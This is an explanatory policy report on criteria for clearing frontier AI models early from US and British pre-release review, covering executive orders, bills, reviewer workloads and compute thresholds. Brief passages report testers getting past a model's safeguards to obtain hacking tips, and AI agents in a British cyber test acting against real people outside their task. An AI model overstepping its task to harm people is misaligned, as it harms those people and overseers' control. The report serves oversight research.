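# Criteria for Clearing a Frontier AI Model Early from Pre-Release Review

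## What early clearance is and what the reviewer must decide

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as the newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of these models can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals and banks run on, and governments worry that some could help people make biological weapons. A few governments therefore test the most capable models before the public can use them. A pre-release hold, or hold, is a fixed period before release during which the developer waits and a government may test the model. The full review is the complete set of government tests that a model gets if it stays for the whole period.

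Not every new model warrants the full review. Developers release small updates and cheaper versions alongside their flagship models, and testing each one for weeks would delay products that add little danger. Early clearance means ending the hold before the period runs out, or skipping the full review. A reviewer can grant it after a quick first sorting (triage), or partway through the review if the first test results look reassuring. In both cases, the reviewer decides with less evidence than the full review would have supplied.

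In the United States, the testers work in two agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Artificial Intelligence Security Center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST had access to new models well before the current arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST their major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting of the tests. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement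 with their developers.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false clearance is clearing early a model that a full review would have stopped or restricted. A needless hold is keeping in full review a model that turns out to be low-risk. The first definition depends on what the full review would have decided, and the second on how dangerous the model really is. If a model passes every government test and later helps someone commit a serious crime, the tests failed, but clearing it early was not a false clearance, because the full review would have let it through as well. False clearances are hard to count because a model that leaves early never gets the review that would have exposed the mistake.

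The harm from a false clearance falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, for instance when criminals use the model to break into a rural hospital's network. The severity depends partly on whether anyone can undo the release. A developer can take a model off its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, once people have downloaded it.

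A needless hold loses the developer sales and shrinks its lead over competitors. It also delays customers, including security teams who want the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and occupies testers whom a riskier model may need. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk consultancy RANE, warns that American limits on the release and export of frontier models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing ones. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to release a model first to a small vetted group, but objected to making that sort of government access process the long-term default. Uncertainty itself also does harm. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that American developers can lose a flagship product with little warning, under criteria that the public has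 never seen.

The developer and the reviewing official have opposing incentives. The developer bears the cost of every day of delay but only a fraction of the harm to third parties, so it has reason to ask for early clearance too often. The official will have to answer for clearing a model that attackers then use, but will rarely hear about the loss from holding a harmless model for a month, and so has reason to grant clearance too seldom. Criteria fixed in advance let both argue from something other than what they each stand to lose.

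A little arithmetic makes the decision clearer. Let *p* be the probability that a full review would stop or restrict the model, *F* the cost of a false clearance and *N* the cost of a needless hold. For simplicity, assume that any model that would pass the full review is low-risk. Clearing early then has an expected cost of *pF*, and holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*N*. Early clearance is the better choice when

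*p* < *N* / (*F* + *N*).

If a false clearance would do 99 times as much damage as a needless hold, the reviewer should clear only models with less than a 1 percent chance of failing the full review. *F* is very hard to estimate because it depends on rare and severe events, so the reviewer cannot use the formula to decide a close case. But the formula shows that a reviewer needs much more than a hunch that a model is probably fine.

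### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The main American arrangement is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but dropped it after speaking with David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who favored light regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because he feared that foreign adversaries would turn models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles reportedly pressed for a voluntary first look at new models. The signed order largely follows their approach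 and shortens the period to 30 days.

The cut means that clearing a model on day 10 saves its developer 20 days under the signed order, instead of the 80 it would have saved under the draft. The cut also leaves the full review with a third of the time the draft allowed. The Congressional Research Service says one possible gap in the scheme is that the review may be too short to find the risks.

Section 3 of the order sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with other offices, 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The benchmarking process is a secret set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It comes first because its results determine which models the rest of the section applies to.

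Officials then need a capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that qualifies for government access before release. The order gives no figure for this threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing. On a literal reading, the NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. A separate clause lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development meets the designation, but it does not identify the official who gives the answer.

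If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to the model "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that use a covered model to strengthen their defenses before everyone else gets it. The developer and the government choose them together. In the text, the 30 days run up to the trusted-partner release, although people often describe them as a wait before public release, which may come later.

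The order sets a review period of "up to" thirty days with no minimum, so a reviewer who has seen enough after a week can stop there and still comply. But the order has no test for what counts as enough, and it does not require a finding even at the end of the period.

The clearest early exit in the order comes before the 30 days begin. If the government determines, based on the benchmark, that a model is not a covered frontier model, it has in effect cleared the model early, and neither the access period nor the joint selection of trusted partners starts. If that determination is wrong, the model misses testing, and hospitals, banks and utilities lose the head start they would have had as trusted partners. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model could fall well below the threshold and still give dangerous help with biology.

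Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer who refuses access, or who releases a model on day 12, does not violate the order. In the American case, a "hold" is a wait the developer has agreed to. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an analysis arguing that the administration could not lawfully have gone further on its own, because a permit system would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* accepts that the clause rules out an "FDA for AI" but points out that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous model is just what a mandatory regime would need.

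Others doubt that the program is voluntary in practice. After the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Although the order confers no power to stop a release, the government has shown that it can use other powers. A developer who knows this will treat an early clearance as permission and a refusal as a warning.

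### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the government would share the classified threshold with developers only "as appropriate". The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10 and when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) appeared on October 13. A left-right coalition had called for its publication, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

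Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources, some of whom were briefed on White House meetings with industry. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

If a model must meet all three conditions to be reviewed, failing any one exempts it. The closed-source condition is easy to check but has little to do with danger. It excludes open models however capable they are, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so the bar rises as new models come out. A model that would have qualified in August could fall outside the framework by the following spring because competitors had overtaken it, even if it could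 still break into a power company's network just as well. National security risk is largely what the review is supposed to discover. Using it to decide which models get reviewed requires someone to guess the result beforehand, and without a definition, two careful officials could guess differently about the same model. The phrase may be broader than the order's cyber benchmark, which would let reviewers consider biological risks too, but this is unclear from the reported wording.

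Axios also reported that models would spend the 30 days in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they mean to release. This makes sense for testing, since an early version may lack abilities that the final one has. It also means that the model is nearly ready for sale when the period starts, so more of the wait delays its release. Several administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge, so it is unclear who could sign an early clearance and who would be responsible for a mistaken one. The reporting also doesn't describe any rule for ending the 30 days early. According to Axios' sources, many companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework, so their models would be sorted out of the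 review before any testing.

### Proposals for a binding hold

Congress has considered several bills that would write pre-release review into law. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the most detailed on timing. It would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

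Warner's bill sets a minimum wait of 21 days, whereas the executive order sets a maximum of 30. The section of the bill that creates the requirement has no clause for ending the period early, so a reviewer who was satisfied on the second day could not shorten it. The only way to avoid the wait would be to show that the model is not a frontier model, and the definition is broad. It covers any model that "could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board within NIST would develop the tests for applying the definition. The bill would let a developer contest the requirement to enter a model in a public registry of frontier models. This is close to an appeal over whether the model is covered, but it concerns registration and not the 21 days.

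Even so, Warner's bill would require developers to wait but not to act on the test results. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that developers could release a model without government approval or completed tests, and could ignore the NSA's security advice. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the testers run out of time. Belmore (2026) reported on October 1, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that an objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate.

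A draft under negotiation in September went further. It would have given the government power to block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Under such a power, a hold could become a legal barrier that early clearance would lift. The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation program for advanced AI. In September 2026, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment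 on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so legislation for any binding hold would probably have to be reintroduced in the next one.

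The European Union relies on duties that developers carry out themselves. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models and sets out how they should manage the severe risks that the Act calls systemic.

### An early fast track and four criteria

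The idea of a quick route through review predates these arrangements. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill for a federal permit system, which it announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the bill clause by clause. The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations starts in the lowest tier, which has no restrictions. Above that threshold, developers must register their training plans and test every month. If a system scores 80 percent on any one of certain benchmarks, it moves up to the high-concern tier, and training must stop until the developer has a permit. High-concern systems need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and deployment.

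For some applicants, though, the bill offers a fast-track form of less than two pages. Its examples of who should qualify include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators, all of which have a specialized purpose. thezvi objected to sorting applicants by purpose, arguing that the decision should depend mainly on what the underlying system can do, because an official can't be sure that people will use it only as the developer claims. The objection is a good one, because developers could use the same form for a weather forecaster built from scratch on atmospheric data and for one built on top of a frontier language model, though only the first is plainly harmless.

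A usable rule for early clearance therefore has to rest on evidence about the model and about what its release would change. There are four main candidates:

- Training compute: the developer used too few arithmetic operations in training for dangerous abilities to be likely.
- Comparison with a reference model: the new model is no more dangerous than one that testers have already assessed.
- Dangerous-capability test results: the model scores well below the threshold on tests of whether it can help cause severe harm, for example through hacking or biological weapons.
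- Marginal risk: the release adds little to what people can already do with other models and tools.

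## How much reviewing capacity early clearance frees

These criteria matter more when testers have less capacity to review models in full. If a government had enough evaluators for every release, early clearance would only save developers time. In practice the teams are small, so spending a week on a harmless model leaves them a week less to review a dangerous one.

### Staff and budgets

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress supplied $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at roughly $350,000 a year and adds allowances for overhead, contractors and computing. With those included, $15 million pays for about 33 people.

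Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives it roughly 100 employees, while the institute reports more than 100 technical staff alone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has over three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's budget at an eighth of the British one. The two funding ratios are compatible because Transformer counts the loan and the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. Together they imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

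The European Commission's AI Office says it has more than 125 staff, but their work includes promoting the use of AI and writing guidance on the AI Act. The office doesn't hold models for review before release, so few of its staff do comparable work.

CAISI's budget may shrink before it grows. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and $10 million alone would pay for about 22 people at the same rates. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, enough for about 59 people. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. Transformer reported that a House bill would authorize $20 million, the most a House spending ceiling allowed.

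The center has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The White House removed one director after four days in April 2026, and the next resigned within months. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head in November. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center has a staff of about 30, so this would be a large loss if the three stopped supervising tests, though they may continue to do so from the White House.

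### The pace of releases and reviews

CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is about two a month since its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Not all were pre-release reviews, since the center has also tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. The total also doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was.

Developers are releasing models faster than that. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Each company thus introduced a leading model about every two months. In May, CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. If all five developers kept that pace, they would release 30 leading models a year. Smaller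 and cheaper versions could easily double that to 60.

There is little good public information on how long reviews take. Neither government appears to have published how many days it spent on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it may have had access earlier. The New York Times reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips, but a full review has to look for many weaknesses, not just one.

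Most of the labor goes into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model's score depends on the tools and instructions that testers give it, so they must try many set-ups before they can trust a low score. IFP explains that they also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Reviewers who skip this work tend to underestimate the model, which leads to false clearances.

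### The workload arithmetic

Suppose developers submit 60 models a year and a full review takes 20 staff-weeks, or five people working for four weeks. These numbers are illustrative because no government has published actual figures. Reviewing every model in full would take 60 × 20 = 1,200 staff-weeks a year.

Now suppose each model first goes through a screen that takes 2 staff-weeks, and the screen clears 60 percent of them. Screening all 60 models takes 60 × 2 = 120 staff-weeks. Reviewing the remaining 24 takes 24 × 20 = 480. The total is 600 staff-weeks, half the original workload.

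More generally, let *n* be the number of submissions, *s* the cost of screening one, *C* the cost of a full review and *q* the share that the screen clears. Screening every model and fully reviewing the rest costs *n*[*s* + (1 − *q*)*C*], compared with *nC* for reviewing them all. The difference is *n*(*qC* − *s*), so screening saves time only if

*q* > *s* / *C*.

If a screen takes 2 weeks and a full review takes 20, the screen must clear 10 percent of models to break even. If it clears fewer, the testers would do better to go straight to full reviews. The table shows the yearly workload for 60 submissions with two different screen lengths.

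| Share cleared | 2-week screen | 6-week screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,200 staff-weeks | 1,440 staff-weeks |
| 30% | 960 staff-weeks | 1,200 staff-weeks |
| 60% | 600 staff-weeks | 840 staff-weeks |

A longer screen should make fewer mistakes, but it uses up some of the reviewing time that early clearance saves. Testers can recover part of that time if they can reuse the screen's results in the full review. A screen made up of the first 2 weeks of the full tests would add no work for models that stayed in review.

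The formula assumes that every full review takes the same staff time, so it overstates the savings from early clearance. The models that a screen clears are mostly weak, and a full review of a weak model probably ends sooner. Suppose that the 36 cleared models would have taken 10 staff-weeks each and the other 24 would have taken 35 each. The average is still 20, and reviewing everything still takes 1,200 staff-weeks. But clearing the 36 now saves only 360 staff-weeks, minus 120 for the screen, so the workload falls by a fifth instead of a half. The break-even share rises to 20 percent, because *C* should be the average staff time needed to review the models that the screen clears.

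The starting point may also be too generous. If the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 already removes most of the easy cases, a second screen will clear fewer models.

Even the halved workload may be more than CAISI can handle. In the $84 million plan, running evaluations and monitoring the field account for about a quarter of the direct cost of the center's main tasks. A quarter of 33 people is eight or nine, and at 45 working weeks each they supply about 400 staff-weeks a year. That is a third of what 60 full reviews would take and two-thirds of what the screened workload would take. The NSA's testers would add to this, though their number isn't public. Still, the rough comparison suggests that testers couldn't fully review every model. Without a deliberate screen, they would have to cut most reviews short or leave some models out, and the order of arrival might decide which.

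An agency with all 1,200 staff-weeks could spend 120 on screening and give each of the 24 remaining models 45 staff-weeks instead of 20. Whether that makes the public safer overall depends on how many dangerous models the screen lets through.

### Limits on moving the freed staff

Clearing a model early frees useful staff time only if the freed reviewers can do the work that is waiting. An expert in network intrusion can't take over a test of whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen. CAISI depends on other agencies for some of its expertise. The government-wide group described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* draws experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. These experts have other jobs, so clearing ten models early based on their hacking scores may not make any more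 biologists available.

Hiring fills such gaps slowly. According to NIST, jobs at the center require US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco. Classified tests need people with security clearances and rooms approved for secret work, so a spare evaluator without a clearance can't help with them. Pay is another obstacle. Below the senior leadership, the British institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

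Test facilities can also become unavailable all at once. In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and assigned several teams to tighten limits on internet access and monitor the agents as they worked. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume. Clearing other models early could not have restored the paused tests, because the institute lacked a safe place to run them.

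The timing of releases matters as much as the yearly total. The six Anthropic and OpenAI models named above arrived roughly in pairs, in spring, early summer and September, possibly because companies watch each other's launches. A full review of 20 staff-weeks takes five people for most of a 30-day hold, so a team of nine can't quite manage two at a time. If four leading models arrive in the same month and none is weak enough to clear, the screen adds eight staff-weeks of work and saves no review time. Spare staff time in a quiet month can't be saved for a busy one, although testers can use it to build new tests.

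Several staff at the British institute have reportedly been signed off work with stress, according to Koopman (2026), *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, an article in the London newspaper City AM. An agency under that strain may use the time it gains from early clearance to bring workloads down to a bearable level. That is a sensible use of the time, but it doesn't produce more reviews.

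### When two governments test the same model

American and British testers often examine the same model for the same dangers. If both countries spent 20 staff-weeks on each of the 24 models left after screening, the second country's reviews would add 480 staff-weeks. Their institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, which could save some of that time.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made sharing harder by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before giving them to the British institute. Koopman reported the request on September 25, and Infox.ru's *США попросили OpenAI и Anthropic отложить доступ Британии к новым моделям ИИ* (2026) credits the story to Politico. A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. Anthropic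 had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, saying access was at first limited to American organizations, but the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's position is still fragile because it has no legal power to demand a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

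If British testers can start only when American testers finish, a developer that wants both reviews before launch must wait for two periods instead of one, and the testers have just as much work to do. Early clearance by the Americans would then help the British testers too, since they would get the model on day 10 instead of day 30. But the Americans would have examined it only briefly, so the British would have less earlier work to build on.

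Some of the repeated testing is worthwhile. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This supports a second review only weakly, because CAISI may have found problems that the companies didn't publish. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. Unless CAISI shares them privately, the British institute cannot tell which tests it could safely skip.

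### Early termination of merger waiting periods

For decades, American merger law has imposed a waiting period that officials can end early. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies see a possible threat to competition, they can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for documents, which they do for about 2 or 3 percent of deals in a typical year. Otherwise, the companies can merge when the waiting period ends.

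Companies could ask for early termination of the waiting period. Staff reviewed the filing, and if neither agency wanted to take action, they ended the period and published a notice naming the deal. Before 2021, most filers asked for early termination, and the agencies granted most of the requests.

On February 4, 2021, the two agencies suspended the practice. They cited the change of administration and an unprecedented number of filings, and said they expected the suspension to be brief. The commission's two Republican members objected to delaying deals that raised no competition concern. The number of reported transactions did rise sharply, from 1,637 in the 2020 fiscal year to 3,520 in 2021.

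This supports the view that fast clearance needs staff of its own. The agencies had to check every filing within 30 days anyway, because that was their deadline for a second request. Early termination also required them to check the easy filings sooner, agree with each other and publish the result. When filings doubled, they could avoid this extra work, with no downside for themselves, by letting the 30 days run out. They had already stopped granting early termination once, for about two weeks in March 2020, when the pandemic forced them to switch to electronic filing.

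But a shortage of staff can't explain the whole episode. Filings had fallen to 1,805 by the 2023 fiscal year, close to their level before the surge, but the suspension lasted more than another year. The new leadership was more suspicious of mergers than its predecessors and had less reason to speed up their clearance. A fast track that officials may suspend at will can therefore disappear for policy reasons, even after the workload returns to normal.

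The same could happen with AI models, because the executive order's access period also ends with or without a finding. An overworked office could stop granting early clearances and let each model wait out the full period. Developers of harmless models would lose weeks, and the reviewers would save only the effort of deciding early. That would free no time for dangerous models unless the reviewers also stopped testing the harmless ones.

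Early termination returned in February 2025, when a longer merger notification form took effect. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that the form would take filers an average of 68 extra hours. The form asked for more about the companies' overlapping products and their reasons for the deal, so that staff could recognize a harmless merger from the first set of papers. Reviewers of AI models could similarly require developers to submit training records and detailed test results with any request for early clearance. If that cut the screen from 2 staff-weeks to 1, the break-even share in the first example would fall from 10 percent to 5. The testers would still need some of that week to check the developer's results independently.

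## Screening releases by training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A reviewer can apply this criterion first because it requires no testing. The developer knows the figure when training ends and has a good estimate before it starts, because reserving tens of thousands of chips for months requires calculating how long the job will take. A reviewer can read the figure off a form in minutes, so a compute screen saves time even if it removes very few models from review.

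### Estimating the figure

For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*.

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

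A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above the European Union's line of 10^25 and below California's line of 10^26.

A reviewer can check the result against hardware records. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training the example model would take 30,000 of these chips about 13 weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it. A cloud company records this use, so it can confirm the order of magnitude of the training compute without seeing the model's design or data.

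For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, counting only that tenth would lower the estimate to 7.2 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the policies of the time did not specify how to count such models. A reviewer should ask whether the developer's *N* includes all parameters or only those used for each token.

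Estimates from outside the company are much rougher. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, infers compute from benchmark scores when developers don't disclose enough. In its checks against known cases, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch's range ran from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, nearly the whole gap between the European and Californian thresholds. A reviewer therefore needs the developer's own records.

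### What the European and Californian lines trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers. The developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, so a low compute figure does not by itself exempt a model from these duties.

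California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which dates from September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Orrick, 2025). Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Among other duties, these large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments, disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally (Mayer Brown, 2025). The revenue condition spares small companies the paperwork, but it should not be part of a test for early clearance, because a model from a company with less revenue can be just as dangerous.

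Neither law makes a developer wait before release. If a law's compute threshold is slightly too high, a developer avoids some reporting and evaluation duties, but a government that used the same threshold for early clearance would let a model be released without testing it. The legislators also did not find that every model below their thresholds was safe.

The two laws also treat modified models differently. The AI Act's Recital 111 counts the compute used before release for pre-training (the first long run on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. When one company modifies another's model, Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, that would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Few modifications come close to that amount, since fine-tuning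 typically takes less than 1 percent of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California's law adds the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run, so a lightly modified version of a model already over 10^26 FLOP also exceeds the threshold.

By 2026 the European compute threshold looked outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex in April, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on July 27 postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The National Law Review reports that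 the duties for general-purpose models, including those that pose systemic risk, stayed on their original timetable. California's law provides for reviews of its definitions, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that one factor in those reviews is whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model.

### The argument over compute in 2024

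The main arguments for and against compute thresholds date from 2024. At the time, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no developer had yet officially reported one.

Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and base decisions about safety measures on the examination. They reasoned that more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. They conceded that every link is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they considered the alternatives harder to use early on. Capability tests need a finished model and expert staff, and a developer can train a model to do badly on them. A developer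 who cuts compute to stay below a threshold normally ends up with a worse model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so a threshold at that level would exempt universities and most start-ups.

Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable for any fixed threshold, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Hooker also pointed out that, under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

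Some of Hooker's examples compare parameters, which exaggerates the gap in compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, a ratio of about five. This still matters to a reviewer, because a model trained with about a fifth of the threshold compute can be stronger than one trained at the threshold.

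### Why a low figure can hide a capable model

Later developments have undermined one part of the case for compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning afterward usually added about 1 percent to the compute total. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and ability to be gradual. But within months, developers found ways to improve models much more through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

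OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it beat the company's earlier GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it took less compute to train. By that estimate, a reviewer who cleared every model trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 would have cleared a stronger one. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it, but new methods let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an older one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

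Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning could not keep growing so much faster than the rest of training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute, so the forecast has not been checked.

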